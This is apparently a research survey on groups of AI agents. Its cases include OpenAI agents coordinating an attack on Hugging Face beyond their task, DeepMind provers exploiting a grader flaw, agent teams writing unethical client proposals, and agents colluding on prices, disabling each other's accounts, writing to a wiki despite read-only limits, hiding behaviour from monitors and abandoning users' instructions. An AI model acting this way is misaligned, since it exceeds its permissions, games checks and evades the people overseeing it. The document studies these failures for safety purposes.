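He also separates three kinds of autonomy. The agents clearly made their own plans and, to some extent, organised themselves. But he finds no evidence that they invented a new final goal, since they were still trying to pass OpenAI's test. If he is right, much of their apparent devotion to the collective may have been a way to pass the test. The experiments that could benefit only other agents are harder to explain this way.

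### The security explanation

A third reading is that weak security was mostly to blame. According to Rao, the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that OpenAI ran unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated environment and did not monitor them adequately. She thinks calling the agents "rogue" can obscure these failures.

OpenAI's own chronology supports much of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the software service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

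Weak isolation explains how the agents met and reached the internet, but not why so many then helped each other. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone would prevent similar incidents. Rao proposes fixing the security problems and then giving many agents a safe place to leave messages. If they organised themselves again, poor security would not explain their cooperation.

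### Written reasoning as evidence of commitment

Much of the evidence for commitment comes from what agents wrote before acting. A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produces its actions, and Grinbaum treats it only as a record of the reasons an agent gave. Written reasoning can still affect behaviour, because a model's next step depends partly on what it has already written. Rao suggests changing an agent's written reasoning and checking whether the agent then acts differently.

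Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it". Since what the agents wrote about ethics had so little effect on what they did, their written promises to help the collective may also be weak evidence of commitment. Actions that set back the agent itself are better evidence, and some agents did crash or end their own runs during experiments for the group.

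These examples are also uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators warn that this may have made the group look more coordinated than it was. They are not certain, for example, that KAM1196A kept its promise.

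### How to tell one agent from many similar ones

Similar agents can behave alike without influencing each other. Two of the OpenAI agents separately thought of creating a personal mailbox on the board. The first mailbox never received a message. After the second was created, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and explicitly copied the idea. Wijk and colleagues could tell which agents had the idea themselves and which copied it because they had traced who wrote and read particular messages. Such tracing can show that one agent influenced another, but agents that influence each other may still have separate goals.

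To see how much the group influenced these agents, investigators could compare them with agents that never found the board but had the same model, an impossible task and a similar budget. If many of those also tried to attack outside companies, the shared situation would explain much of the behaviour; if few did, contact with the group probably mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but it found the transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues by searching for signs of the intrusion or use of the board.

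To test for full commitment, investigators could study agents that still had a good chance of passing. Suppose one learned that the scorer checked only the flag. A fully committed agent would tell the others before submitting, even if the delay made it fail, whereas an agent that cared only about its own result would submit immediately.

Changing the wording of messages could show whether cooperation was a trained habit. Rao suggests removing words such as "peer" and "collective" while keeping the factual content, or describing the other agents as competitors. Agents fully committed to a goal should still cooperate after the wording changes, but those with a habit that depends on talk of teamwork might not. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs produced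 such misbehaviour.

None of these comparisons would show by itself that the group was one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' test for that is whether a single goal predicts how the whole group responds to a change. The group may have faced such a change by early on 12 July, when all eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. But many ordinary members stopped with them, and the attack had not produced useful information about the scorer, so the fall in activity has several possible explanations. A better experiment would be to stop only the coordinators and see whether other agents took over their work to pursue the same goal.

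## Teams of AI agents set to work on a shared task

OpenAI started each of the agents that attacked Hugging Face on its own task and meant it to work alone. Other researchers give a whole group one task from the start, tell the agents to work together, and supply the message boards and shared files that OpenAI's agents had to improvise. If a common goal makes many agents one, these teams should act more like a single agent than the OpenAI group did.

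### A hundred agents proving conjectures

Google DeepMind set up a team of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on a shared task. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes the experiment. Clark summarises the paper in *Import AI 472*, as does The Next Web in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

The agents had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple problems to unsolved ones. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and an automatic grader accepted or rejected each proof. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. They were told to collaborate and warned that any attempt to bypass the grader would earn no credit. But they also had a reason to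 compete, because once the grader accepted a proof, the system locked that problem to the agent that had submitted it.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found a flaw that made the grader accept worthless proofs. These proofs went into the library with the valid ones, and agents that looked there for good technique worked out how to exploit the flaw. The exploit later spread through messages too. Within 27 minutes, the team had "solved" the other 34 problems.

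| Response to the exploit | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Never noticed it | 62 |
| Refused to use it and objected | 24 |
| Used it despite the rule | 9 |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5 |

Nearly two-thirds of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit refused to use it. Prover-beta checked the library, told three other agents privately that "we have been swindled", and stopped proving anything until the organisers restored order. Prover-rho confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and quit. Others demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems.

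Nobody outside the team prompted these protests, and nobody answered them, because the researchers read them only after the run. DeepMind's whistleblowers could complain about a proof but could not dispute it, remove it from the library or penalise its author. A honeybee, by comparison, can eat an egg that another worker has laid. According to The Next Web, the same behaviour appeared among the agents in independent runs.

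### Loyalty to the team and commitment to its goal

If an agent's only goal is that someone proves the conjectures, a fake proof harms that goal by closing the problem to honest provers. An agent fully committed to the goal would therefore turn against teammates who cheat. An agent loyal to the team might instead keep quiet or start cheating too.

The agents that hesitated and then cheated seem to have wanted credit for themselves. One of them, watching the problems disappear, wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" Seeing others cheat can give an agent a reason to cheat if it wants credit, but not if it wants genuine proofs.

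For example, suppose an honest attempt has a 50% chance of success, and an agent thinks a cheat has a 70% chance of being caught and earning nothing. Honesty is worth 0.5 problems on average and cheating 0.3, so the agent stays honest. Once others are cheating, there might be an 80% chance that one of them claims the problem first. Honesty is now worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, less than the 0.3 for cheating, so the agent switches. Seeing cheats go unpunished makes switching even more attractive. One agent decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

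The whistleblowers' motives are harder to identify. Reopening the problems would serve the common goal, but it would also give the complaining agent another chance at credit. Some agents may have refused only because their instructions forbade cheating. Prover-phi guessed that the organisers had planted the problems as a test of alignment, so it may have behaved well because it thought it was being watched. Prover-rho gave up little by quitting, since it had publicly warned that no problems were left.

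A better test would give every agent equal credit for each proof the grader accepts. Fake proofs would then raise everyone's score, and an agent that exposed them would be acting against its own interest.

No single goal predicts what the whole team did. If the team wanted genuine proofs, it had no reason to produce fake ones, and if it only wanted to get past the grader, 24 members had no reason to object.

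### Teams that serve the client better and behave worse

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied teams whose members did not compete for credit. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave each agent a role and told the team to work towards a common goal. They then gave the same task to a single agent running the same model. They call a model "aligned" when its behaviour fits the rules its developer has published, which for Anthropic's Claude models is a document called a constitution.

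Ten of the 12 tasks were for a consultancy of AI agents, in which managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and one agent wrote the final proposal. Each task resembled conduct that had led a US federal agency to take action. In one, a bank wanted 25% more profit from consumer lending. Its most profitable customers included poorer households and members of some minority communities, who often refinanced their loans or paid late fees. An AI grader marked each proposal for business value and, separately, for ethics, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution.

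The other two tasks were for a software team with a project manager and several coders:

- **News recommendation.** The program had to pick 50 articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more. The ethics score fell with the share of false stories it picked.
- **Sepsis treatment.** The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The ethics score fell with the share of sepsis cases it missed.

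All scores ran from 0 to 1. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, for two versions of Claude.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did more for the client than single agents did and scored worse on ethics in all three settings. In the consultancy setting, part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, and refusals received full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues left out refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, down from 2.92.

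They also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. The raters gave the teams an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72, a somewhat smaller gap than between the AI grader's averages of 0.42 and 0.85.

#### How the teams lost sight of ethics

In one run of the bank task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans instead. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team proposed seeking customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records to help the bank defend itself to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

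Transcripts from the consultancy suggest that dividing the work was partly responsible. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns that agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did not consider. The team became more united because colleagues ignored emails from the agents that objected, and then stopped writing to them.

Reviewers did not reliably help either. In one run of the news task, a coder devised a plan that maximised misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second had written a more balanced program but approved the plan anyway. Shen and colleagues also found that simple review steps did not close the gap. Their evidence about the gap's causes is weaker than their evidence for the gap itself, because it comes mainly from reading transcripts.

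Not all models show the gap. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but remained in the news task. The two OpenAI models tested showed little or no gap. GPT-4.1 already scored poorly on ethics when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send their emails in the right format.

Full commitment would not have prevented the problem. If the common goal is the client's profit, a fully committed member has no reason to object to a profitable but harmful plan. The members that raised concerns were the least committed in this sense. A team closer to full commitment would depend even more on its designers to write the right limits into the goal.

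Another of Shen and colleagues' experiments suggests that shared aims make a team more efficient, whether the aims are good or bad. They created 90 consultancies and told some of the agents in them to ignore ethics. They then looked for the teams with the best trade-offs between two scores, meaning that no other team beat them on one score without doing worse on the other. In each of these teams, either every agent had been told to ignore ethics or none had.

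### Two million agents without a common task

Moltbook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment without being given a common goal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Superminds Test* whether such a large society could do better than its best member working alone. They planted agents that looked like ordinary users, had them post three kinds of task, and did not steer the discussion.

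| Task | Posts | Posts without outside replies | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Expert-level exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 discussions reached the right answer |
| School arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 replies were correct |
| Adding the next number to a count | 50 | 70.0% | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that commonly power Moltbook's agents, got 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions right when they answered alone, compared with 0.14% for the society. But nearly all of this difference comes from questions that no agent tried to answer. On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussions produced three right answers, while GPT-5.2 alone got five right and Sonnet 4.6 alone got seven. That sample is too small to show much about whether discussion helps or harms.

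The arithmetic task is better evidence of what the agents could do together. Each fact came from a different planted agent, so a correct reply required combining several comments. Of the 12 replies that attempted the problem, 11 were correct. The agents could combine information but rarely took part. Interaction was also limited across the site, where even popular posts drew mostly single replies and few continuing conversations.

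Li and colleagues conclude that a large population is not enough to produce collective intelligence, but their results do not show that a common goal is what was missing. Besides a common goal, DeepMind's agents had a shared library, a grader and instructions to collaborate, any of which could explain why they interacted more.

Agents working on a common task may not pool what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always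 right.

### Goals that no member has

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that a group of AI agents could have a goal that none of its members has. They compare such a group to a termite colony. It would be unreasonable to describe a single termite as trying to build a mound, but we can predict the colony's behaviour well by supposing that it is trying to build one, which is to take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards it.

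Hammond and colleagues think that AI tools too simple to have goals of their own might also combine into a group that appears to pursue one. For example, a social network's moderation bots might together push its users' political views in one direction. They separately discuss dangerous abilities that a group might have but its members lack. One program might plan experiments, another predict how molecules behave and a third make chemicals, and together they might produce a dangerous compound that none could design alone. Hammond and colleagues call discussion of such effects in advanced AI "quite speculative".

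The AI consultancies offer a possible example. Suppose an agent judges a proposal by multiplying its business score by *w* and its ethics score by 1 − *w*, then adding the results. It prefers the team's plan for the bank to the single agent's if

5.5*w* + 2.5(1 − *w*) > 2*w* + 7(1 − *w*)

which is true when *w* is above 0.56. The team chose as an agent with a high *w* would, although the same model working alone chose as if *w* were lower.

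But the team's ethical limits may have dropped out when the managers divided up the work, so that the team was not weighing ethics against profit. Researchers could check by making the profitable plan more harmful in small steps. An agent with a fixed *w* would switch to the fairer plan at a predictable point, whereas a team that no longer took the harm into account would not.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a clearer case of agents serving a goal they may not have had. Hackers used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents, which together carried out the espionage. The hackers had this goal from the start, so it did not emerge from the group.

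### Testing and monitoring groups

Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies the safety of systems with many agents. His first lesson from recent incidents is that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe. He therefore advises developers to test groups as well as individual models, and finds that they still publish very few group tests. The consultancies' failures support his advice, since tests of Opus 4.1 alone would have missed most of them.

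He also warns that copies of one model can fail together. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, agents sharing a limited computer system all tried to push their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

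For this reason, Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different AI model from the ones being watched, ideally one from a different model family. If one monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, adding a second with the same miss rate but independent mistakes reduces the share missed by both to 1%, while adding a copy that misses the same actions leaves it at 10%. Mixing families also guards against the favouritism that Cassel and colleagues found in some models towards their own family.

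AI monitors can still fail when they come from a different model family than the agents they watch. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research suggesting that an AI manager may misjudge an agent's work if a poor review could get that agent shut down. Anderson adds that if developers train agents against a monitor, the agents may learn to hide bad behaviour from it instead of stopping.

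Anderson also predicts that groups of agents acting against their developers' wishes will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. Ambitious goals are harder to achieve alone, so agents that have them get stuck more often and have more reason to recruit others. He admits that the Hugging Face attack gives only mixed support for this, because those agents looked for help when they got stuck but kept the modest goal of passing a test.

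Training that fixes one problem can also create another. Agents that learn to follow a coordinator may obey other agents too readily. But when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left out both.

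In DeepMind's experiment, cutting agents off from each other for safety would have stopped the whistleblowers from discovering the fakes and warning others. Agents may also find ways to communicate anyway. Clark reports that in June 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although their task was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. DeepMind's researchers recommend giving agents official channels that humans can inspect, ways to settle disputes, and penalties that increase with repeated offences.

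### Whether agents that disagree are safer

Some researchers think AI systems are safest when they have different aims and check each other. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect advanced AI to grow like a city rather than as a single mind. They argue that training each model to please its users cannot keep billions of agents in order, and that agents will need institutions like those that govern people. A court works because judges, lawyers and juries have defined roles, whoever fills them. Similarly, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring program for discrimination. They think no mind or group of minds should be the only judge of its own conduct.

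The DeepMind experiment partly supports this. Even among agents running the same model with the same rules, some noticed the cheating and resisted it, but they had no power to stop it. If a few of them could have suspended doubtful proofs until someone checked them, the exploit would probably have spread less. The consultancies provide similar evidence, because their dissenters could not block a proposal.

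But agents with different interests do not always check each other. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the sellers could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the private channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. An AI inspector could similarly collude with the company it inspects if both gain from a favourable report.

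Conflict between agents can also do damage. Anthropic told three copies of one model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without mentioning the others. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's work. With two older models, most runs ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

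The evidence therefore supports Evans and colleagues only under certain conditions. Differing agents are a safeguard if they can block each other's harmful actions, do not profit from colluding, and have someone outside the group who can settle their disputes. The outsider is needed because a truce between agents is not always what their users want. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. After it won, the other two handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.
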